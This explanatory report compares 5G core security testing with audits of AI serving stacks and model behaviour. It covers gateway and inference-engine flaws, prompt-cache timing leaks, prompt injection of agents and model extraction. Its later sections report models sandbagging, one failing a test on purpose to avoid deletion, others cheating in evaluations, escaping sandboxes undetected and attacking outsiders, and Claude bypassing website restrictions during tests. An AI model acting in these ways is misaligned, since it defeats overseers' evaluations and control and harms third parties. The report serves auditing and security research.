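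In *From Control to Chaos*, Akon, Toufikuzzaman and Hussain (2025) extended the analysis to proxies and roaming between operators. They split the model into six parts to check separately, tested 61 properties and found ten types of attack, five of them new. Most flaws already known from direct calls also applied to calls through a proxy or between networks.

Their work also showed that the earlier model had missed one attack because its builders overlooked the check of an attribute when a function granted a service. A clean result from a model checker therefore depends on how faithfully people translated the specification, just as a clean SCAS report depends on which cases the laboratory ran.

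### How much applies to commercial cores

None of these studies tested the service-based interfaces of a commercial core. Sagratella and colleagues had a commercial product but could not reach those interfaces, and Mancini and colleagues note that vendors often withhold direct access to their software, even from outside testers they hire. The lack of published faults is therefore weak evidence that commercial interfaces are sound.

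Researchers have fuzzed some commercial 5G cores from the radio side. Chen and colleagues describe one project that found 119 vulnerabilities across seven open-source and commercial cores. CoreCrisis tested three open-source cores and one commercial core and found 15 exploitable vulnerabilities, whose effects included loss of service, bypassed authentication and billing fraud. These totals combine commercial and open-source products, so they don't give a failure rate for commercial ones. The tests also used messages from phones and base stations, which follow different protocols from the calls between network functions.

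Faults in open-source code can still reach paying customers. Ella Core, which its developers released for private production networks in January 2026, reuses free5GC's protocol libraries. Ramachandran and colleagues say that faults in those libraries carry over to it. A company called NewPlane sells a commercial version of Open5GS. An operator buying a core should ask which open-source components it contains and check whether the versions in use have published faults.

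The formal analyses apply more widely because they examine rules that every vendor is supposed to follow, but a particular network's exposure still depends on its settings. For instance, an operator that issues tokens only for named functions avoids the problem of a token that works for every function of a given type.

### Specifications and failure signals

The studies differ most in where their tests came from and how the testers knew that something had failed:

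| Study | Source of the tests | Sign of failure | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giambartolomei and colleagues | General web attacks | Unauthorised access or slow service | Whether a slow page counts as a failure |
| Chen and colleagues | 3GPP's OpenAPI files | Mainly a server error | Whether the fault is real and what caused it |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | Source code and a catalogue of patterns | Mainly a crash or exhausted memory | Who can trigger the fault and what it disrupts |
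| Akon and colleagues (2023) | A model of 3GPP's written rules | A counterexample | Whether the model matches the rules |

Testers could apply general web tools quickly, but these led them to the console and database because those resemble parts of any website. With the OpenAPI files, a program could reach the telecom functions themselves. It could work out the fields, data types and many of the links between requests for ten network functions, without an engineer writing each test by hand. 3GPP states the authorisation rules in ordinary prose across several documents, so Akon and colleagues had to build their model manually. This also meant that 3GPP could answer a later report by offering a different reading of the text.

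A clear failure signal allowed thousands of tests to run without a person judging every response. It also left less room for dispute, since a developer can hardly defend a server error caused by omitting an optional field. By contrast, Giambartolomei and colleagues had to decide that a long delay on free5GC's login page was a successful attack while a short delay on Open5GS was not.

Such signals don't reveal free5GC's token fault or most of the flaws in the standard. To find those, a tester needs a rule stating whether each request should succeed.

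An auditor of a model API could fuzz the gateway and file storage in the same way if the provider supplied a machine-readable schema. Status codes would not help the auditor find harmful answers from the model, because these normally arrive with the same success code as helpful ones.

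## Testing the software that serves a model

The gateway, inference engine, caches and tool connectors around a model are ordinary programs, and a telecom tester would recognise most of their faults. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories mentioning language models that GitHub, a code-hosting site, published between January 2025 and January 2026. It found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were injection, in which a program treats an outsider's text as part of its own commands, and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds data from a message without checking that this is safe.

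The result is slightly circular, because advisories take their labels from an existing catalogue, so even a new kind of fault would probably get an old label. Two of the researchers also classified 100 of the advisories by how an attack could reach the software. They found supply-chain risks in 44%, excessive model permissions or autonomy in 20%, and prompt injection (text that manipulates a model) in 18%.

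Most telecom tests have a use here, though several need changes:

| Layer | Closest telecom test | Does it apply unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | TLS test and port scan | Yes, but neither shows what the gateway does with the text it forwards |
| Keys and permissions | Access-token cases | Nearly; the tester has to repeat them on every route into the server |
| Third-party packages | Rejection of tampered software images | Yes |
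| Inference engine | Vulnerability scan and fuzzing | The scan does; fuzzing also needs overlapping requests |
| Caches shared by customers | Token cases for network slices | No; the evidence is in response times, not in a wrongly accepted request |
| Queues | Handling of overload | Partly; the tester has to measure other customers' delays |
| Tool connectors | Token for the wrong service | Yes for permissions, but not for the text that leads the model to use a tool |

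### Gateways and API keys

Many customers reach models through another company's router, a gateway that chooses a provider and forwards the request. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read and change everything sent between the customer and the provider. Proxies in the 5G core have the same weakness when security is only hop by hop.

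*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which researchers found malicious code inserted into tool calls, access to decoy credentials they had planted, and one transfer out of a digital wallet they controlled. A router like this could still pass a TLS test, because both of its connections may be properly encrypted. Both papers propose running the sensitive part of the gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that customers can check which code handles their text.

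Checks on API keys can fail in ways that the 5G token cases would miss. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had an injection fault in the database query that checks a customer's key. Someone without a valid key could read and possibly change the gateway's database. Attackers exploited the fault within 36 hours of its disclosure (The Hacker News, 2026, *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the fault to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). CISA also confirmed attacks on a separate command-injection fault in the same gateway (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

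The 5G test for a bad signature suggests sending a random value. LiteLLM would probably have refused a random key and passed an equivalent test. To find the fault, a tester would have had to fuzz the key field or read the code.

A fault in Triton, Nvidia's open-source inference server, shows a different limit. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) classes it as an authentication bypass through an alternate path and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. The 5G test that sends a request without a token could catch this kind of fault, but not if the tester tried only the main route. The auditor should use a port scan and the provider's list of interfaces to identify every route, then repeat the key tests on each.

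Nvidia fixed this fault in release 26.03. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for May covers eight vulnerabilities in all. By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed release 26.03 among the versions affected by newer faults. An audit that finds the server fully patched therefore needs to give the date of that finding.

### A compromised gateway package

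On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from any machine that installed them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads.

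PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing credential exposed by a compromised version of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers apparently uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and never changed the main code repository, so reading LiteLLM's source code would not have revealed the problem. HCSEC's reviewers had similar difficulty matching Huawei's products to their source code. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made software bundle) were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

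LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, rebuilt their release process and compared earlier packages with the source code. They found no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) names Veria Labs as an independent reviewer of that work. The developers also began signing their Docker images, although the attack had come through the Python packages.

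The telecom test of signed images also applies well to model-serving software. An auditor can submit a harmlessly altered package to the deployment system and check that the system rejects it. The auditor should also check who holds the signing key, since signatures don't protect against someone who has stolen the key.

### Faults in inference engines

Inference engines share faults because their developers have copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes unsafe deserialisation in engines from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern to Meta's Llama framework. Products that reuse free5GC's libraries inherit faults in the same way. An auditor who finds such a fault in one inference engine should therefore check the provider's other engines for it.

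Public records show several more kinds of fault in vLLM. The records include *CVE-2026-22778* and *CVE-2026-27893* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and *PYSEC-2026-2018* in OSV, a database of faults in open-source software.

| Record | Class of fault | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD, CVE-2026-22778 | An error message leaks a memory address, which makes a separate fault in an image decoder easier to exploit | Attacker runs code on the server | 0.14.1 |
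| NVD, CVE-2026-27893 | Two files override the operator's refusal to run code supplied with a model | A malicious model runs code on the server | 0.18.0 |
| OSV, PYSEC-2026-2018 | Unsafe deserialisation of data from API users | Loss of service, possibly code execution | 0.11.1 |

The fault in the second row would have misled anyone who reviewed only the settings. The operator had switched the risky feature off, and the configuration would have shown it as off, but the engine did not apply the setting. An auditor needs to test that a setting works as well as check its value.

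Two minor faults can also combine into a serious one. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes two such faults. An error message disclosed an internal name, and a documented feature did not check whether a client was entitled to use the memory it requested. Together they could let an outsider without an account take over the server, steal the model or alter its answers. Wiz reported the faults to Nvidia in May 2025, and Nvidia released a fix in August. According to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, Nvidia patched more than a dozen Triton vulnerabilities in the same update.

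The SCAS vulnerability scan applies directly to all these published faults if the tester knows which versions the provider runs, but it cannot find unreported faults.

### When one customer's request affects another's

An inference engine handles many customers' requests together, so some faults appear only when particular requests overlap. FivGeeFuzz, the fuzzer for 5G interfaces, varied the order of requests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that varies their timing as well. GRIEF generates schedules in which valid requests arrive together, compete for memory or stop partway through. It selects schedules to explore further based on response times, resource use and cache activity.

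Random variation makes it hard to tell a fault from a normal difference between answers. GRIEF therefore repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions, with random sampling turned off. If the answers differ, it examines the first position $p$ at which they do:

$$\Delta = L_p(y'_p) - L_p(y_p)$$

Here $y_p$ is the piece of text in the original answer, $y'_p$ is the piece in the repeated answer, and $L_p$ is each piece's log probability in the repeat run. If the original piece is still among the leading candidates and $\Delta$ is small, the two were nearly tied and a rounding difference can explain the change. A large $\Delta$ suggests that something in the engine altered the original answer.

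Zhao and colleagues ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by class adds up to 13. The engines' developers have confirmed ten:

| Class | Listed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another or crosses a boundary between them | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows others severely | 4 | 2 |
| The engine crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

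The corruption faults are the most worrying because nothing appears to go wrong. In one fault, a request reused cached results that belonged to a different request. Zhao and colleagues gave a model maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem by itself, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. Answers were corrupted only in the last condition. The corrupted answers were usually fluent and well formed, and the server reported no error.

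The researchers then replaced the triggering text with two unrelated texts, and the corrupted answers did not change. This suggests that an attacker could corrupt another customer's answer but could not choose what replaced it or read the customer's text.

The slowdown also produced no crashes or error codes, so a tester who checked only for those would have passed the server. A test server normally began answering in about 12 milliseconds. When one client repeatedly sent a certain kind of permitted request for 47 minutes, only 16 requests from the other eight clients began to receive an answer. Service returned to normal once the client stopped.

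These experiments used small models on a single processor, so the figures may not match a large commercial service. Faults of this class also appear outside GRIEF's findings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a combination of requests that crashes a vLLM worker and cuts off all its clients until the worker restarts.

### The audit of prompt caches

A cache can also reveal what other customers have sent. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a stored one, the engine can skip some work and answer sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast response may mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

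Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used their own accounts and long prompts of random letters, so an accidental match with a real customer was practically impossible. For each test, they measured 250 response times for prompts that might be in the cache and 250 for new ones, then compared the two sets:

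$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{cached}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \right]$$

$F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$. Without caching, the two curves should be about the same, and $D$ should be small. The researchers set the threshold so that chance alone would produce a positive result about once in 100 million tests. No test cost more than $8.44.

The researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one model's cache across all customers. Using response time alone, they could tell cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. With short prompts, accuracy fell to chance. They also tried to work out an unknown prompt piece by piece but could not do so in practice. The main risk was therefore that someone could confirm a guess about a long prompt.

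Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the model whose cache had been shared globally. On GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, caches were shared only within a customer's organisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had documented.

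The timing test found no difference at DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's API reported when it used the cache. "Not detected" at the other providers may therefore mean either that they did not cache prompts or that the timing difference was too small to measure.

An auditor can test a model API with two customers' keys, much as the 5G token cases test network slices. The API could pass that test and still leak information through its response times, so the auditor should also run a timing test, which takes little enough effort to repeat after each major change.

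### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a customer's traffic can still see the size and timing of each message. Calls inside a 5G core also reveal their size, but a model API often streams a private answer over the public internet a few letters at a time. TLS encrypts the letters but adds a nearly constant number of bytes, so the length of each piece remains visible.

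McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted traffic were enough to identify a topic. They recorded encrypted answers from 28 models to 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on these measurements. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, where 100% would mean perfect separation of the topic from the rest. Answers from Amazon's and Google's models were harder to classify, with scores between 71% and 84%.

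The paper's most alarming figure is weaker than it looks. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an observer looking for one conversation in 10,000 could find 5% to 20% of the targets without a false alarm. If $r$ is the share of targets found and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 11,716. With $r = 0.2$, precision could be as low as 7%. The researchers acknowledge that they extrapolated. Their results show that the leak exists, but not that it would allow reliable mass surveillance.

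McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of padding to each message, which lowered the classifier's score on one Microsoft-hosted model only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who both work for Microsoft, think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques.

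All 28 models could have passed 3GPP's TLS test, which checks protocol versions and ciphers. An auditor of a model API also needs to record their own traffic and measure how well a classifier can identify topics from it. No standard yet sets an acceptable score, so the auditor and whoever commissions the audit have to agree on one beforehand.

### Permitted queries that reveal the model

3GPP publishes most of what a 5G network function must do, so its design holds few secrets, but a closed model's weights are valuable and its answers reveal information about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in ordinary queries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width of the internal layers and estimated that recovering the full last layer would cost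 under $2,000.

A model scores the possible next pieces of text by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix, so detailed scores leak information about that matrix. OpenAI and Google responded to the attack by changing their APIs to make the extraction harder. The attack recovered only one layer of the model's weights, which is far from a working copy.

A conformance test cannot catch this by checking one request at a time, because the API should answer each request. The auditor has to consider what someone could learn from many permitted answers combined. Timing can also reveal information. Gu and colleagues' cache audit, for example, produced evidence about undisclosed details of an OpenAI model's design.

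Auditors need some of the same output, such as log probabilities, to detect changes to the weights. A provider could keep log probabilities out of the public API and give them to auditors under contract.

### Text that directs tools

The fault in the LiteLLM gateway arose because the program mixed a caller's key into a database command. The standard remedy is to pass the key separately so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because developers' instructions, users' questions and text from web pages all reach them in one sequence.

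The risk is greatest when the model controls tools. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In one scenario, the user was well intentioned, and the attacker only had to alter a document that the agent would later read.

A 5G function that reads a subscriber's record does not normally treat its contents as instructions, and a signed statement can identify a request's original caller. A tool connector usually receives a valid key and a well-formed call, but no information about whether the call originated with the user's request or with instructions in a stranger's document.

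Tests of a connector's permissions still work regardless of what text led to the request. If the provider promises that users must approve payments or deletions, the tester can also check whether any go through without approval.

Permissions cannot prevent misuse of actions that the connector is allowed to take. For example, an assistant with permission to send email for its user can send the wrong email. A behaviour test can check whether the model does so after reading a misleading document.

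### How much an outsider can see

An auditor with two accounts on a public API can test keys, permissions, error messages, response times and the size of encrypted messages. The cache and traffic studies worked this way on commercial services. Most of the engine faults were in open-source software that researchers could inspect or run themselves. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a closed provider uses the same engine, has patched it or has written its own.

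Some tests would also be irresponsible on a live service. Zhao and colleagues' slowdown test would have cut off real customers if they had run it on a commercial API. A commissioner who wants this layer tested should ask the provider for:

- a list of the gateways, engines and connectors in use, with versions and update dates;
- an isolated copy of the serving stack with at least two customer accounts;
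- logs of cache activity and memory use, and log probabilities for confirming suspected faults;
- the results of the provider's own tests, including any that it stopped or left out.

Frontier developers have published little of this kind of testing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented how far their prompt caches are shared, which gave Gu and colleagues a specific claim to test. Anthropic's account of its 2025 infrastructure faults explains why its quality checks missed them, but it is not a security test. No frontier developer appears to have published a test report on its own serving stack as detailed as a SCAS evaluation, which lists the versions tested, the test cases and their results.

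## Testing how the model behaves

A UDM that accepts one expired token fails the token test, even if it refused many others first. The laboratory needs very few attempts, because code that rejects one expired token will reject the next. Each of the nine cases in the test therefore represents a very large class of similar requests.

Nobody has managed to sort the requests people send to a model into classes like these. A model that refuses a dangerous question may answer it when the wording changes, late in a long conversation, or on the next attempt. An auditor therefore has to work from samples, and allow for the possibility that the model might recognise the test or act outside it.

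### The same words from different people

A request to find faults in software can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers. Mozilla wants to find faults so that it can repair them, but a criminal could send the same code with the same question. A test that counted every useful answer as a failure would penalise the model for helping Mozilla.

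Anthropic has moved part of this decision out of the model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two products' documentation, they are the same model, but Fable, the version for general release, has added classifiers. An account's right to use Mythos therefore works somewhat like the permitted service in an access token, and an auditor can test it similarly. A behaviour result for one product doesn't apply to the other, even though the weights are identical.

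The difficulty remains among Fable's own customers. A user can write "I work in a hospital", but that doesn't prove who they are the way a certificate would. An auditor can send each sensitive request with and without such a claim to see how much it changes the answer.

A test plan can also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, a prompt only 20 pieces long has $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list, and real prompts often run to thousands of pieces.

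### Identical requests, different answers

Random sampling is only one reason identical requests get different answers. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the highest-scoring next piece of text, yet its answers usually vary.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that an open-weight Qwen model, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

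The variation arises in four steps:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer may calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.
2. The number of requests in a batch depends on how many other customers are using the server.
3. To save time, the engine divides its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition.
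4. The scores shift slightly. If two candidates are nearly tied, the other one may now come first, and everything after it follows from the changed text.

The same request can get different answers because the engine processes it in a batch with other requests, which the customer can't control. Given exactly the same batch, the engine returns exactly the same answers. Engineers often attribute the variation to processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is not a cause in ordinary inference.

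The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds to do what the standard engine did in 26.

An auditor with an isolated copy of the serving stack should ask for a repeatable mode, in which identical requests get identical answers, so that a second person can reproduce a failure exactly. This mode does not reduce the number of tests needed, because adding even a comma makes a different request, which may get a different answer. Most customers also use the standard engine at a higher temperature, where a bad answer may appear once in a hundred attempts. The auditor should therefore measure failure rates with the customers' settings and use the repeatable mode to investigate the failures.

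### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests at random from a defined set, sends each one once, and gets no forbidden answers. If the model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance is 4.9%. A model that failed more than about 1% of the time would therefore have failed at least once in 95 out of 100 such audits. Statisticians call this figure a 95% upper bound. For $n$ trials without a failure, it comes from setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

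$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, the auditor needs about three million trials without a failure. The auditor may be able to afford that many requests, but judging the answers is harder. One person spending a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic grader is much faster, but even if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, someone would have to check 3,000 false alarms.

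A single failure decides the token test, but one bad answer among these 300 would have raised the upper bound only from 1.0% to 1.6%. Whether that is acceptable depends on a limit that the auditor and the commissioner should have set before the test. If a forbidden answer could lead to deaths, they may reasonably decide that one is too many, as 3GPP does for tokens. That rule makes the model easier to fail, but it doesn't make a pass more convincing, because the upper bound after a clean result is still 1%.

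The calculation also assumes more than many audits can deliver:

- **Independent trials.** An auditor might send 30 prompts ten times each. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, there are really only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%.
- **Accurate grading.** If the grader misses half of the bad answers, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of about 2%.
- **A representative sample.** The bound applies to the set of requests from which the auditor drew. A set written in formal English reveals little about slang or Swahili.

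None of these bounds covers an adversary who chooses the inputs. If one prompt in ten million gets past the safeguards, random testing will probably never find it, and the average failure rate will look very low. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly and may see a failure rate close to 100%.

Testers therefore measure a model's resistance to attack by how much effort a successful attack takes. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This figure depends on who did the testing. It can show that one model is harder to attack than another, but not how likely a determined attacker is to fail.

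### When a low score reflects weak testing

An auditor may also want to know what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. It includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and several attempts. If the auditor does this badly, the model scores low and looks safer than it is.

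Whether a model passes a test can depend solely on how many attempts it gets. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and a harder one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. At a 30% success rate, an auditor who allowed one attempt would have a 70% chance of recording a failure, and three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

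Low scores on tests of a model's restraint need the same care. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security exercises in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether a model that was stuck would attack people unconnected to the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why some runs stopped short of an attack.

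| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
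| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their scores should be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text, and Järviniemi and colleagues think longer runs could have raised its score. The stated reasons are only indicative, since many runs involved several reasons and some were hard to interpret.

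Refusals also complicate the score. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (December 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting the monitor. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. An audit report should give both the 45%, which indicates what the model can do, and the 16%, which indicates what it tends to do.

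Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, this worries regulators because developers add certain safeguards only when a model's measured abilities cross a threshold. A model that hid its abilities could be released without them. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's work, says that some models could sandbag when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy research institute, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The two accounts are compatible if "spontaneously" refers to ordinary tests, because the prospect of deletion gave this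 model a reason to fail.

High scores can be wrong too. AISI has caught models cheating in its capability evaluations, and it treats its count of such cases as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. The auditor has to read a sample of full transcripts, including successful ones, before trusting a high or low score.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a UDM, recent AI models often infer that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it makes this inference would pass the audit and then misbehave with customers.

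In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. The figure comes from AISI, which published the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The post is based on a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

Given that number, auditors of this model can almost never assume it accepts a test scenario as real. The number does not show that the model concluded it was in a test 96% of the time, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test of a pre-release version, so it is not a rate for every audit, let alone for conversations with customers.

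Other published figures measure different things. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology) gives a figure for an earlier model, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's measurements of Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Result | What the testers counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
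| Mythos 5.2 | 96% | Runs in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation | 凤凰网 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Audit transcripts in which internal measurements linked awareness to a choice the model made | cheema |
| Mythos Preview | About 29% | Transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be in a test | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Mythos 5 | 2% | Runs in which its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test | Järviniemi and colleagues |
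| Mythos 5 | 45% | Answers that identified an alignment test when testers asked about the purpose | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6 | 80% | Evaluations that it correctly identified | IAPS |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | IAPS |

(An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as opposed to how capable it is.)

The rows for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 show that a model can recognise tests far more often than it mentions them. An auditor who searches the reasoning for words such as "test" will therefore undercount how often the model recognises one. The undercount may get worse, because newer models can do more without writing anything down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve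 only problems that would take the student about six minutes.

Auditors most need to know how awareness changes behaviour, but there is little evidence on this. Cheema points out that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The 43% figure comes closest because it covers only transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a real choice, but it doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse.

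Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions a model may have, which bias a test's results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack freely because nobody would get hurt, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. They say they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment, because Anthropic's later models also suspected an alignment test much more often. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret too, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

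The same caution applies to a perfect result. AISI found no examples of unprompted sabotage of safety research in four Claude models, including Mythos Preview. This is welcome evidence, but a count of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs, and Mythos Preview's awareness of testing in other transcripts weakens the evidence further.

A model should not fail an audit just because it suspects it is being tested. One that suspects a test in every conversation, including real ones, and behaves well each time would be safe to use. Cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test, and Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude. An auditor can look for it by comparing the model's behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. If the model behaves worse as the scenario becomes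 more convincing, the auditor should give more weight to the convincing version. Access to the model's internals may also help, as it did in Anthropic's measurements.

Even a careful developer can miss serious problems. After several Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

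### Tests that reach real people

Fuzzing a 5G network's unified data management (UDM) function may crash it, but in an isolated laboratory the crash does no further damage. An AI agent, however, may pursue its task in a way the tester did not foresee.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers:

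- It exploited a basic software fault to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

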